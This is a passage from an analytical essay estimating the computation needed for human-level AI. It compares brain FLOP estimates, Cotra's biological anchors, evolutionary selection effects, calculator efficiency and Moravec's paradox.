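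Byrnes starts from Carlsmith's calculation and takes values near the low end: 10¹⁴ synapses, at most one spike per second and one FLOP per spike, which gives at most 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. He then argues that the true requirement is probably much lower, because a programmer who understood how the brain learns could write the same procedure directly for a chip, without simulating neurons. Similarly, multiplying two numbers directly on a laptop is orders of magnitude faster than simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator as it multiplies them.

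He later added a real example. The Super Nintendo, a games console from 1990, ran at about 3 megahertz. A programmer trying to imitate it perfectly struggled to make his software run at full speed on a 3-gigahertz PC, a thousand times faster. Less faithful imitations ran the same games well on 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s.

Byrnes cuts his estimate by perhaps a factor of 100 for this reason, though he says he has no justification for that particular number. This is why he calls 10¹⁴ FLOP/s a "very conservative upper bound". But his 10¹⁴ counts only synapses. Updating 10¹¹ neurons at 5 FLOP per millisecond each would take another 5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. The bound is conservative only if a good program can avoid most of that work, which is plausible but which nobody has yet demonstrated.

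Jacob Cannell, who has written at length about the brain's efficiency, replied that a graphics card can't use its full speed on this kind of problem. The card reaches its advertised rate when it multiplies *dense* matrices, in which nearly every entry is nonzero. The brain is sparse, since most possible connections don't exist and most neurons are inactive at any moment. Cannell estimates that to run it as dense arithmetic, the card would have to process 10¹⁵ connections, most of them zeros, 100 times a second. That is 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, a thousand times what Byrnes allowed.

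The speed of a card's memory is a further obstacle. When a card runs a single brain-like network, it uses each connection strength about once before moving on to the next, so it must fetch roughly one byte per operation. At 10¹⁴ operations per second it would need to fetch 10¹⁴ bytes per second, but an RTX 4090 can fetch only 10¹². By this estimate, a single mind would need about 100 cards.

Each mind needs less hardware if many minds share the same connections, because a graphics card can fetch each value once and use it for all of them. In a discussion of his essay *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell estimated that about 1,000 graphics processors could run about 1,000 copies of one brain-sized network. He and Byrnes therefore agree on roughly one processor per mind when running a thousand minds, but disagree about whether a single mind could run on one processor. Both also assume that someone knows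 the right algorithms. Cannell thinks this knowledge is what's missing, and Byrnes worries most that researchers will overlook an important principle and make up for it with brute force. The computation needed with known algorithms could then remain far above 10¹⁴ FLOP/s even if the minimum is below that.

### How much memory?

Byrnes responds to the memory problem by arguing that a machine needs to store only what the person knows, not the brain's synapses. He guesses that about a tenth of the cortex holds the kind of knowledge found in a large language model, and that this would compress to about 10¹⁰ bits. At that rate, the contents of the whole cortex would take up about 10 gigabytes, which an RTX 4090 could read through 100 times a second.

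Moravec had counted synapses. He allowed one byte for each of 10¹⁴ synapses, which comes to 100,000 gigabytes, 10,000 times as much.

In 2024 Byrnes raised his limit to 100 gigabytes after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. A mind that needed all 100 gigabytes wouldn't fit in the 16 gigabytes of memory he had assumed, but he stood by his conclusion about gaming PCs.

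Cannell objects that compact storage requires extra computation. A computer has to do extra work to use a compressed file, for example, and the brain may have so many synapses because they avoid this kind of work. Byrnes doubts this because he thinks the language model GPT-3 does more thinking per FLOP than the brain does. He estimates that the language areas of the cortex use about ten times as many FLOP for a single thought as GPT-3 uses for a comparable step. The estimate depends on what counts as comparable, so it doesn't settle the argument.

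### Does every molecule matter?

All these estimates ignore most of the brain's chemistry. Including it would be staggeringly expensive. Carlsmith cites estimates by Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) for simulating the brain at different levels of detail:

| What the simulation tracks | FLOP/s |
|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ |
| Individual neurons and their spikes | 10¹⁸ |
| The chemicals involved in metabolism | 10²⁵ |
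| The states of protein complexes | 10²⁷ |
| The random behaviour of single molecules | 10⁴³ |

If intelligence required simulating every neurotransmitter, as Yudkowsky's character Humbali suggests, a graphics card would be hopeless and so would every computer on Earth.

One reason to doubt that a simulation of the brain must track individual molecules is that neurons affect one another only through the signals they send, so a model that sends the right signals in response to the right inputs can replace a cell, whatever happens inside it. Another reason is that the brain's chemistry is noisy. When a spike reaches a synapse, the chance that a given release site releases any neurotransmitter varies from less than 10% to more than 90%. People can think despite this randomness, so their abilities can't depend on exactly which molecules go where. A simulation could probably replace the molecules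 with a random number, which takes little computation to generate, though the neuroscientist Erik De Schutter told Carlsmith that the brain might control this randomness in more complicated ways.

The amount of computation needed to simulate a process also doesn't measure how much useful computation the process does. Rosa Cao, another of the experts Carlsmith consulted, pointed out that interactions between proteins simply happen in the brain and are "free", while a digital computer has to work them out step by step.

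The best evidence on the other side comes from the worm *C. elegans*. It has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986, yet as of 2020 nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the real worm across a wide range of situations. Some of the missing detail clearly matters, but the failure to simulate the worm doesn't show which detail, and it falls far short of showing that all of it does.

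The worm project is also an attempt to copy a particular nervous system. Yudkowsky accepted that copying a particular person might require molecular detail, but Carlsmith asks only whether a machine can do the same tasks. One of his examples is to read a paper submitted to the journal *Nature* and, within a week, write a review as good as an average reviewer's. A machine could do that without any reviewer's memories and without real or simulated neurotransmitters.

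## How much computation did it take to produce a human mind?

The brain's computation per second indicates how fast a finished machine must calculate. Multiplying that speed by the time brains have been running gives a rough estimate of the computation it took to produce them. The result depends enormously on the starting point, which could be one person's birth or the first animals with neurons.

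Cotra (2020) calculated both in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*. Transformative AI (TAI) is software that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and Cotra estimated how much compute people would need to train it with the methods of 2020. She started from six *biological anchors*, which are quantities from brains or evolution used as reference points.

### One childhood

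Cotra allows a billion seconds, about 32 years, for a newborn to reach peak productivity. If the brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the computation in one upbringing is:

10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP

That much compute cost about $10 million at the prices she assumed for 2020. It is only ten times as much compute as DeepMind used to train AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft.

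The calculation leaves out the evolution that produced the newborn's brain. Hundreds of millions of years of evolution shaped that brain's layout and ways of learning. Babies may also start with some sense of what faces look like, how languages work and how solid objects behave. So 10²⁴ FLOP is enough to produce an adult mind if you already have the equivalent of a newborn's brain, but the figure doesn't measure how much computation it would take to find that design. Counting from conception instead of birth would hardly change the total, because an embryo develops from a genome that has already evolved.

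The AI systems of 2020 learned far less efficiently than children do. A person would need about 3,000 years, or roughly 100 lifetimes, to read GPT-3's training text, yet Cotra judged the model much less useful than a human in virtually all language-based jobs. AlphaStar played the equivalent of 400,000 years of StarCraft, while human professionals train for a few years.

She therefore moved her median for this anchor up by three orders of magnitude, to 10²⁷ FLOP, and admitted that the size of the shift was somewhat arbitrary. She also reasoned that if 10²⁴ or 10²⁵ FLOP were enough, some company could easily have paid for it and would probably have trained a transformative model already. So she ruled out anything below the 10²³ FLOP used to train AlphaStar and discounted amounts up to 10²⁷, which raised the median to about 10²⁸. Even so, she gave this anchor a probability of only 5%.

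### All of evolution

The evolution anchor starts the clock with the earliest nervous systems, about 600 million years ago, or roughly 10¹⁶ seconds. For a typical ancestor, Cotra takes a creature like a nematode, a tiny worm. She assumes that 10²¹ such animals were alive at any time and that each one's nervous system performed 10⁴ FLOP/s:

10¹⁶ seconds × 10²¹ animals × 10⁴ FLOP/s = 10⁴¹ FLOP

Nematode worms can reasonably represent the whole of evolution in this estimate. Together they perform about 10²⁵ FLOP/s, slightly more than the roughly 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP/s of seven billion humans, and for nearly all of the period there were no humans.

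Other figures include Scott Alexander's 10⁴⁵ and the 10⁴³ that Yudkowsky uses in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. Yudkowsky attributes his figure to an unnamed person in about 2006 and says he has forgotten the exact number.

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, made a similar estimate using insects. They multiplied 10¹⁹ insects by the 10⁵ neurons of a fruit fly, then multiplied by ten to account for all other animals, which gives 10²⁵ neurons alive at once. They wrote that simulating a billion years of this neural activity in one year would take 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ FLOP/s, depending on how much detail of each neuron the simulation includes, or 3 × 10³⁸ to 3 × 10⁵¹ FLOP in total. Cotra's figure falls inside this range, although the inputs they list seem to give 10³⁴ FLOP/s at the low end, which would put her figure just below the range.

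The two working examples, a childhood and all of evolution, differ by 17 orders of magnitude in computation. (The gap of thirteen mentioned earlier uses Cotra's adjusted lifetime figure of 10²⁸.) A childhood's computation is enough to train a mind when the design already exists, while evolution's was enough to find the design, starting from nerve nets of a few dozen cells and with no designer.

The 10⁴¹ FLOP estimate counts only computation inside nervous systems. Evolution also depended on bodies, food, predators and weather, which a computer would have to simulate. *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* (Sempere, 2022) raised this problem, and *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) collected estimates of the extra computation. Sempere's own estimate, from 5 × 10²⁷ to at least 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP, would be negligible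 next to 10⁴¹. A simulation of the whole Earth down to its molecules would take 10⁶⁰ FLOP.

Ahuja and Schmidt spent about fifteen hours trying to work out how crude a simulated world could be and still have a chance of producing intelligence. They gave up, partly because the answer would no longer describe what evolution did. Shulman and Bostrom doubt that the best environment for evolving intelligence would imitate nature closely, and point out that AI programs often develop in very simple artificial worlds. They may well be right, but nobody has yet evolved general intelligence in a simple world.

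### Four anchors in between

For her other four anchors, Cotra imagined training a neural network somewhat more powerful than a brain. She used one formula for all of them:

Training FLOP = F × H × N

F is the computation the network performs in the time a person thinks for one second. Cotra set it at 10¹⁶ FLOP, ten times her figure for the brain, because she expected 2020 designs to be less efficient than nature's.

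H is the *effective horizon*, which Epoch AI describes as the amount of data needed to tell whether a small change to the system helps or hurts. A network that predicts the next word of a text gets feedback almost at once, but one that runs a company might not get it for years. The effective horizon was Cotra's biggest source of uncertainty, so she made separate estimates for short, medium and long horizons.

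N is the number of training examples. It depends on the number of *parameters*, the adjustable values inside a network that training sets. Cotra gave her brain-sized network 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses. From experience with existing networks, she estimated that N grows roughly as the number of parameters to the power 0.8. At this size, that means one or two examples per parameter. With one example per parameter and a horizon of a year, the formula gives:

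10¹⁶ × (3 × 10⁷) × (3 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 10³⁸ FLOP

The genome anchor keeps F and uses an average horizon of about five years, but it cuts the number of parameters to 7.5 × 10⁸, the number of bytes in the human genome. The idea is that evolution searched among compact genomes that each code for a large brain, and that engineers might find a similar shortcut.

| Anchor | Calculation | Median FLOP | Probability |
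|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 10⁹ seconds, then adjusted upwards | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | F × 32 seconds × N | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | F × 5 years × N for 7.5 × 10⁸ parameters | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | F × 9 hours × N | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | F × 1 year × N | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | 10¹⁶ seconds × 10²⁵ FLOP/s | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

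The remaining 10% covers the possibility that 2020 methods would need even more computation than the evolution anchor predicts. Cotra's medians come from multiplying ranges of values, so multiplying only the middle values reproduces those medians only to within about a factor of ten.

Her case for a long horizon also draws on evolution. A transformative system would probably have to learn new skills about as efficiently as people do, and natural selection took many generations to produce animals that learn well. It may take months or years of experience to tell which of two similar animals learns better. But developers can shorten this time for a network by giving it immediate feedback, training it to imitate experts, or breaking a long decision into short steps of reasoning.

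Cotra also tested the genome anchor. She estimated that a network that learns new video games as quickly as a person would need to be at least a tenth the size of a mouse's brain. Training one would cost about $200 million by the ordinary neural-network formula, but only a little over $2 million by the genome formula, because a mouse's genome is about as long as ours. Researchers could easily afford $2 million, yet they had tried to build such a network and failed. She took this as substantial evidence against the genome anchor.

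### Which figures come from a working example?

Only the lifetime and evolution anchors count computation actually performed in producing a human mind. Before any adjustment, each gives a conditional upper bound on the computation needed. The lifetime figure of 10²⁴ FLOP assumes a newborn's brain to start from, and the evolution figure of 10⁴¹ FLOP assumes a world to evolve in and, as the next part explains, perhaps a great deal of luck. The adjusted lifetime figure of 10²⁸ FLOP also depends on a judgement about engineers, so a child's development alone doesn't establish it.

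The three neural-network anchors use the brain's computing speed, but they take the number of training examples from a machine-learning trend that Cotra extended to networks far larger than any that existed. No organism learns by that procedure. Yudkowsky objects in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* that these figures aren't even soft upper bounds, because nobody has shown that the hypothetical network would reach human intelligence at all. Cotra gave a probability of about 80% that the long-horizon network or something needing less computation would work, which may be a sensible bet but isn't an existence proof.

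The genome anchor is only partly an existence proof. The genome proves that 750 megabytes is enough to specify a newborn's brain to a cell that can read it, but not that anyone can find such a compact description with little computation. A short description can still take a long search to find, just as a six-digit safe combination can take days to guess.

### Successes that only survivors can count

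Evolution may have produced intelligence on Earth by a fluke. Shulman and Bostrom compare two possibilities. In one, intelligence evolves on most planets that have life. In the other, it takes so much luck that only one such planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ produces it. Either way, every civilisation that evolves will find that evolution produced intelligence on its own planet. This is an *observer selection effect*, a bias that arises because only certain outcomes leave anyone to observe them.

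The bias directly affects estimates of how much computation evolution's search requires. Suppose evolution produces intelligent life on one planet in a million and uses about 10⁴¹ FLOP on each planet. The expected computation per success is then 10⁴⁷ FLOP, but observers exist only on the successful planet, and they count only the 10⁴¹ FLOP used there. Ahuja and Schmidt list a correction of up to this factor of a million, which they credit to the forecaster Ege Erdil. The existence proof still holds, because 10⁴¹ FLOP was enough once, but a builder who reran evolution with different random mutations couldn't rely on that amount being enough again.

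How much we should worry depends partly on an unsettled dispute about how to reason from our own existence. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the dispute with a fair coin toss. If the coin lands heads, God creates ten people, in rooms 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand, in rooms 1 to 1,000. You find yourself in one of the first ten rooms.

Under the *self-sampling assumption*, you reason as if you had been picked at random from all the people who exist. Everyone is in the first ten rooms if the coin landed heads, but only 1% of people are if it landed tails, so finding yourself in one of those rooms makes heads 100 times as likely as tails. The *self-indication assumption* adds that your existence is evidence that many people exist. That favours tails by 100 to 1 before you see your room number, which cancels the first effect and leaves the odds even.

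Self-indication strongly favours the view that intelligence evolves easily, since vastly more observers would then exist. This effect would outweigh contrary evidence of a trillion trillion to one. Shulman and Bostrom note that many will object to drawing such a strong empirical conclusion from almost no observation. Under self-sampling alone, our own existence doesn't favour either view, because every evolved civilisation finds that evolution produced intelligence in its own case, whether that is easy or hard. Anyone who rejects self-indication therefore has to look at the details of Earth's history.

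### Octopuses, crows and five locks

The selection effect guarantees only that every step needed for human intelligence happened at least once among our own ancestors, so a step that other animals took independently is probably not very hard. Our last common ancestor with the octopus lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless developed large nervous systems, memory and tool use. Crows, whose line split from ours about 300 million years ago, also use tools. Without training, a crow called Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube.

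Shulman and Bostrom see several gaps in this evidence. Octopus or crow intelligence might be unable to evolve into human-like intelligence, much as a chess program can't be developed into a general thinker. Nervous systems evolved only once, before these lineages split, and could have been a lucky accident. No other surviving animal has reached the human level, though humans may have prevented that by getting there first and driving close rivals extinct.

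Timing provides a second line of evidence. The physicist Brandon Carter noticed that intelligence took about four billion years to appear on Earth, which stays habitable for roughly five and a half billion. If intelligence typically evolved much faster, most civilisations would appear earlier in their planet's life than ours did. If it typically took far longer, the rare cases where it evolved would still have to occur before the planet became uninhabitable. Carter concluded that intelligence is probably rare.

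But the timing also limits how many improbable steps there were. The economist Robin Hanson imagines someone who has one hour to pick five locks by trial and error. On average, the locks would take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. You hear only about people who open all five in time. For them, the three hardest locks each take about the same time, perhaps a quarter of an hour, because anyone who took longer ran out of time. The time left over at the end also tends to be about as long as one of these hard locks took.

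Earth has a little over a billion years of habitability left, which suggests a handful of hard steps about a billion years apart. In the simplest version of the model, the chance that n hard steps all finish within a fraction f of the available time is fⁿ. Humans appeared after about 80% of Earth's habitable period. If there were seven hard steps, about 0.8⁷, or 21%, of planets with intelligence would have produced it this early, compared with one in several billion if there were a hundred. The same reasoning makes it very likely that at most one hard step occurred in the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

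These limits apply to the number of hard steps, not to how hard each one was. Lock-pickers who succeed within a short time limit take about as long on a lock that averages a million years as on one that averages ten hours. A single improbable step could therefore still multiply the expected computation for the search by any amount. For someone building AI, it matters most where such a step came, because a programmer can skip the origin of life and of complex cells. The evidence from octopuses and crows makes a very hard step less likely between the first nervous systems and fairly clever animals, but there could still have been one in the origin of nervous systems or in the last stretch to human intelligence.

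### Was the evolution figure predictably too high?

Luck and the computation needed to simulate a world both suggest that 10⁴¹ FLOP is too low an estimate for rerunning evolution. Yudkowsky argues in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* that anyone could have seen it was too high as a forecast of what AI will need. Rerunning evolution was attractive because it didn't require any idea of how to design a mind. But in his view, knowledge tends to accumulate and people who pay for computing look for cheaper methods, so someone was bound to find a better one. He doesn't claim to have foreseen that it would be *gradient descent*, which trains modern neural networks by repeatedly adjusting every parameter in the direction that reduces the network's errors.

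The definition of the present requirement supports him. It is the computation needed by the least demanding method people know, and rerunning evolution is only one method. Suppose another takes 10³⁵ FLOP. The present requirement is then still 10³⁵, even if evolution turns out to need 10⁴⁷ because of luck or 10⁶⁰ because of the number of molecules involved. Corrections that raise the figure for evolution matter only if people can't find a method that needs less computation.

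The record so far also supports him. At 10²⁵ FLOP/s, evolution would have done as much computation as AlphaStar's entire training run in a hundredth of a second. Cotra observes that if engineers were no more efficient than evolution, AlphaStar should have been about as capable as the earliest jellyfish-like animals, but it could beat professional StarCraft players. The AI that OpenAI used in November 2026 to prove that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4 can't have needed anything like 10⁴¹ FLOP either, since that many would take the Frontier supercomputer about three million billion years.

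This comparison somewhat overstates how efficient engineers have been relative to evolution. Language models learn from text that people wrote, so they start with some of the results of evolution's search, as a newborn does. Also, no AI has yet matched everything a human mind can do. But the gap is so large that it could remain even after large corrections for these differences.

Cotra's treatment of evolution favored lower estimates, as Yudkowsky wanted, whereas his imaginary opponent from Open Philanthropy treats errors in both directions as equally likely. Cotra skewed the range for this anchor towards smaller amounts and put 80% of her total probability on the five anchors that require less computation. Although she thought engineers could improve on evolution, she kept the median at 10⁴¹, partly to make up for computation she had omitted, such as whatever came before true neurons.

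It is much harder to say how far below 10⁴¹ the requirement lies. Yudkowsky suggests, without much enthusiasm, that anyone who insists on biological figures should picture a scale running from the computation used by evolution down to that used by one brain, with the present requirement moving towards the brain's level as knowledge grows. He estimates that gradient descent lowered the requirement by ten orders of magnitude. By Cotra's medians, the drop was ten orders for the short-horizon network but only three for the long-horizon one.

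Shulman and Bostrom had the same difficulty when they listed evolution's inefficiencies. Evolution keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal, and much of natural selection acts on contests between immune systems and parasites. An engineer could avoid this waste, but Shulman and Bostrom couldn't say whether that would save 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. Cotra's figure would fall to 10³⁶ FLOP if the saving were 5 orders of magnitude, and to 10¹⁶ FLOP, which a human brain performs in ten seconds, if it were 25.

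## Why do calculators need so little computation where people need so much?

We can measure how much less computation a calculator needs for arithmetic than a brain does. Shulman and Bostrom couldn't say how far an engineer would improve on evolution in designing a mind, because nobody has built an improved one to compare.

### One multiplication

Multiplying 16,986 by 11,398 on paper takes twenty-five single-digit products and roughly as many additions. *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) defines one unit of computing power as the ability to add two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiply them in 80 seconds. A 20-watt brain uses 1,600 joules in 80 seconds, or 1,200 if the person finishes in a minute.

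A chip does the multiplication in one operation. Lee and Bruck (2026), in *Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation*, give 1.31 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) for a 32-bit floating-point operation on a fairly recent chip. That format keeps only about seven digits, so the chip would answer 193,606,432 when the product is really 193,606,428. An exact answer needs a different number format and perhaps a few times more energy. Ten picojoules should be plenty:

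1,600 joules ÷ 10⁻¹¹ joules = 1.6 × 10¹⁴

This leaves out most of what a computer does besides the multiplication itself. Jouppi (2025) points out in *Architectures for the AI Era* that ordinary processors use more energy on control and fetching numbers than on arithmetic. According to course slides from the University of Pennsylvania, a complete multiplication instruction uses between 80 and 1,730 picojoules on two ARM processors. Lee and Bruck give a figure of about 1,300 picojoules for each access to main memory. Even if the computer uses 1,730 picojoules for the instruction and accesses main memory twice, the person still uses nearly 400 billion times as much energy.

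The gap in operations is wider. If the brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, it uses 8 × 10¹⁶ FLOP in 80 seconds, while the chip uses one. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, estimates the brain's speed at between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, so the ratio could be ten times lower or higher.

These ratios count the whole brain's activity as part of the multiplication, though most of it had nothing to do with multiplying. In those 80 seconds the brain also kept the person upright, read the page and moved the pencil. Nobody knows what share to count, but even a thousandth of the brain would use 160 billion times as much energy as the bare multiplication. The ratio mainly measures how poorly multiplication suits the brain. Moravec once guessed that a few hundred neurons, specially rewired for calculation, could do in milliseconds what a whole brain does in minutes.

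The calculator's advantage can't come simply from its being made of silicon, because silicon is just as wasteful when the task doesn't suit it. Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026), in *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, measured a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, on one of Nvidia's B300 chips. With a long text to refer back to, the model did 3.6 billion multiplications and used about one joule for each token (a short piece of text). At one digit per token, it would do 32 billion multiplications to write out the product above, and might still get it wrong. The B300 could have calculated the product directly with one multiplication.

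### Fast steps in sequence

Yudkowsky argues in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* that we should expect brains to do some tasks wastefully, partly because many slow processors can't imitate a fast one when each step needs the result of the previous step. A fast processor doesn't have this problem when it imitates many slow ones.

Here is a small example. Take a four-digit number, square it, keep the middle four digits of the eight-digit result, and repeat:

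1234² = 01522756, which gives 5227

5227² = 27321529, which gives 3215

3215² = 10336225, which gives 3362

A helper can't start on the third line early, because nobody knows which number to square until the second line is finished. With four-digit numbers, 10,000 helpers could get around this by squaring every possible number in advance, but with 100-digit numbers there are far too many possibilities. Helpers could share the work within each squaring. There is no known way to skip ahead in the chain, but this hasn't been proved impossible.

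Neurons are very slow at carrying out steps in sequence. Yudkowsky puts a typical neuron's top rate at about 200 spikes per second, so its spikes come at least five milliseconds apart. People recognise a face or a word in roughly half a second, which leaves time for about 100 spikes one after another. Neuroscientists call the resulting limit of about 100 sequential steps the *100-step rule*. The limit is lower if neurons signal by how often they fire, because it takes several spikes to convey a rate.

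The rule limits the number of steps in sequence, not the total amount of computation, since billions of neurons can be active at each step. It also applies only to quick tasks, because a person who multiplies for 80 seconds has time for thousands of steps. But a million rounds of the squaring game would take a brain at least 83 minutes, even if each round took a single spike and the brain had unlimited neurons. An ordinary processor would finish in about a second or less.

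A slow machine can sometimes make up for its slowness by doing much more work. Yudkowsky imagines a word processor on a computer that runs at 100 steps per second. It might need a billion processing cores, all looking up stored results, to keep up with the typist. Someone who counted those operations would badly overestimate how much computation word processing needs. He suspects the brain's operation count is inflated in the same way.

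This explains long calculations better than it explains the single multiplication. A chip's multiplier is itself a parallel circuit that forms all the partial products at once and then adds them. A brain with the right wiring could probably do the same in well under 100 steps. People take 80 seconds because they lack that wiring and must work through the digits one at a time.

Yudkowsky concludes more about general intelligence from this asymmetry than it supports. A fast enough machine can run any parallel design in sequence with the same number of operations, so fast steps can't raise the minimum computation needed. They lower it only if thinking includes work that the brain now does through a parallel workaround that takes extra operations. Yudkowsky treats it as obvious that fast steps reduce the requirement somewhat. He may well be right, but his argument doesn't establish whether the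 reduction is 10% or a factor of a million. It could be small if most thinking resembles recognising a face, which involves a lot of independent work at each step.

### Precise parts and noisy parts

Yudkowsky's other reason is that precise components can imitate noisy ones with little extra computation, while noisy components need a lot more to imitate precise ones. To imitate a noisy neuron, a chip computes the exact value and adds a random number, which takes an extra operation or two.

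By Luo's estimate, a neuron can convey a quantity to within 1 part in 100. Telling one five-digit number from the next takes a precision of about 1 part in 100,000, which is 1,000 times finer. Averaging reduces independent errors only by a factor of the square root of the number of signals, so the brain would need to average about a million signals.

Neurons could do much better by working digitally. Seventeen yes-or-no signals can represent any five-digit number. Transistors work this way, and are reliable because each one only has to distinguish two levels instead of 100,000. Neurons are noisy, so each signal might need a small group of them voting on it. Yudkowsky accepts that neurons could add 16,986 and 11,398 more efficiently than a person does mentally. He claims only that a neural circuit for this would need more synapses than a chip needs transistors.

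Arithmetic has to be exact because one wrong digit spoils the answer. Much of what brains do tolerates more error, and AI engineers have found that neural networks do too, so they have been reducing precision to save energy and memory. Manohararajah and Thangarasa's model uses 8-bit numbers, and each multiplication with its addition takes about a quarter of a picojoule, roughly a fifth of what Lee and Bruck give for a 32-bit operation. If chips do intelligent work best with less precise arithmetic, then the brain loses little by being imprecise, and the greater precision of chips is less of an advantage in intelligent work than in arithmetic.

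### What a calculator proves

A calculator is an existence proof that one operation and a few picojoules are enough to multiply two five-digit numbers, and this proof doesn't depend on how brains work. For general intelligence, a calculator is only an analogy. Even if brains waste nearly all their computation when they multiply, concluding that they waste nearly all of it when they think requires assuming that thinking suits the brain about as badly as multiplying does.

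There is good reason to doubt that assumption. People found out that brains are bad at arithmetic partly because arithmetic was where machines first beat them. In a 1909 advertisement, Burroughs, which made adding machines, reported that a clerk needed nine minutes to list and add a column of figures by hand and a minute and a half with its machine. Gears were enough for this task, but clerks also did many things that gears could not, which the advertisement left out.

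Abundant arithmetic also did surprisingly little to replace the rest of human thought. In his 80,000 Hours interview, Shulman says the world now does billions of times as much calculation as it did in the days of human computers, without anything like a billion times the economic value, because other kinds of work didn't keep up. He estimates that each doubling of compute has historically brought roughly a fifth of a doubling in the computer industry's revenue.

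### The opposite case

Arithmetic is not typical, because computers have had much more trouble with seeing and walking. In 1988 Moravec observed that computers could play draughts like an adult but had great trouble acquiring "the skills of a one-year-old when it comes to perception and mobility". This is now called *Moravec's paradox*. More recently, Erdil pointed out that computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s but didn't match people at outlining the cats in a photograph until the 2010s.

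Moravec's explanation was that natural selection has had hundreds of millions of years to refine the parts of the brain that animals use to see and move. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and his 1991 essay *The Universal Robot* describes the parts of the brain devoted to it as poorly organised. Erdil adds that a skill must also have mattered a great deal for survival or reproduction to become so refined. He thinks we misjudge how hard a skill is because we look at how much people differ in it. Mathematics looks harder than seeing because a few people are far better at it than the rest, whereas almost everyone sees well.

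In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) compares human abilities to a landscape, with arithmetic and rote memory in the lowlands, chess and theorem-proving in the foothills, and movement, hand-eye coordination and social skill on the peaks. He compares growing computer power to a flood that fills this landscape from the bottom up.

His own figures show that arithmetic is a misleading guide to how much computation other tasks need. To keep pace with a person multiplying five-digit numbers, a computer has to do one operation every 80 seconds. To keep pace with the retina, a tiny part of the brain, it has to do a billion every second by his estimate, which is 80 billion times as many.

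Chess is an intermediate case. Moravec rated Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, at 3 × 10¹² instructions per second when it played chess, about a thirtieth of his figure for the whole brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth, and took the match as support for his estimate of the brain's computing power. The support is weak because he had no independent way to measure Kasparov's efficiency, and later programs have played as well with much less computation. Still, with the methods of 1997, a skill that evolution never selected for took a substantial fraction of a brain's estimated computing power, far more than 10⁻¹⁴ of it.

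Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist, doubts that Moravec's paradox is real. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, published in AI as Normal Technology in January 2026, he argued that nobody has tested it on a fair sample of tasks. Many tasks are easy for both people and computers, such as judging how bright a picture is. Others, such as predicting stock prices or reading undeciphered scripts, are hard for both. AI researchers find neither kind interesting, so they mostly discuss tasks that are easy for one and hard for the other, which makes the two kinds of difficulty look inversely related. The same objection applies to treating the calculator as typical of how much computation machines can save.

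As of late 2026, Moravec's paradox holds for some skills but not others. Vision stopped being a standard example after 2012, when neural networks running on graphics chips suddenly got much better at recognising objects. Narayanan says that self-driving cars are already much safer than human drivers, though he still lists football among the things that are easy for people and hard for AI. Erdil predicted in 2024 that AI would automate abstract mathematics and software before the work of plumbers, mechanics and surgeons. OpenAI's AI-generated proofs about matrix multiplication fit that forecast and are hard to reconcile with Narayanan's view that superhuman AI reasoning is a myth. But he also argued that AI improves fastest where it can get immediate and accurate feedback, and proofs that a computer can check are one of the best examples.

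Researchers solved vision without finding a one-step method for it. When Carlsmith used an image classifier to estimate the computation needed to match the whole brain, the result fell within the range he got by counting signals at synapses. Better methods may lower that estimate, but so far researchers have found no sign in perception of the enormous savings found in arithmetic.

### An argument over whether arithmetic counts

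Cannell's *Brain Efficiency* argues that the brain is close to the physical limits on several measures, but it mostly leaves aside whether the brain's software is any good. Readers cited calculators as an objection. One remarked that people and GPT-3 are both awful at arithmetic compared with a processor's built-in instructions, and wondered how many other tasks are like that.

Cannell answered that such tasks are traditional computer science. He defined artificial general intelligence as doing what the brain does very efficiently, rather than what computers are already good at.

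A critic replied that Cannell's definition excludes the counterexamples in advance. The first computers did arithmetic because brains were very bad at it, and each time someone finds an easy and perfect method for a task, people stop calling the task AI. If an algorithm could do everything a brain does with a millionth of the compute, Cannell's definition would make general intelligence impossible, because the brain would no longer do anything efficiently.

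Cannell said that such an algorithm probably doesn't exist and that the burden of proof was on anyone who thought otherwise. If it did exist, he expected that AI would have arrived earlier, well before chips approached the end of their long improvement. The critic thought this showed only that the algorithm was too hard for evolution or people to have found so far, and admitted that he believed in it mostly because of his prior expectations.

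The critic was right about the definition, which can't show that the brain is efficient, because it counts only tasks the brain does well. Cannell's appeal to history is some evidence against an algorithm that is easy to find, but the minimum computation required can be far less than any algorithm people have discovered uses. He later revised his introduction to limit his claim to the kinds of thinking that brains evolved to do. The narrower claim is easier to defend, but it leaves out mathematics and science, which are much of what people want from AI.

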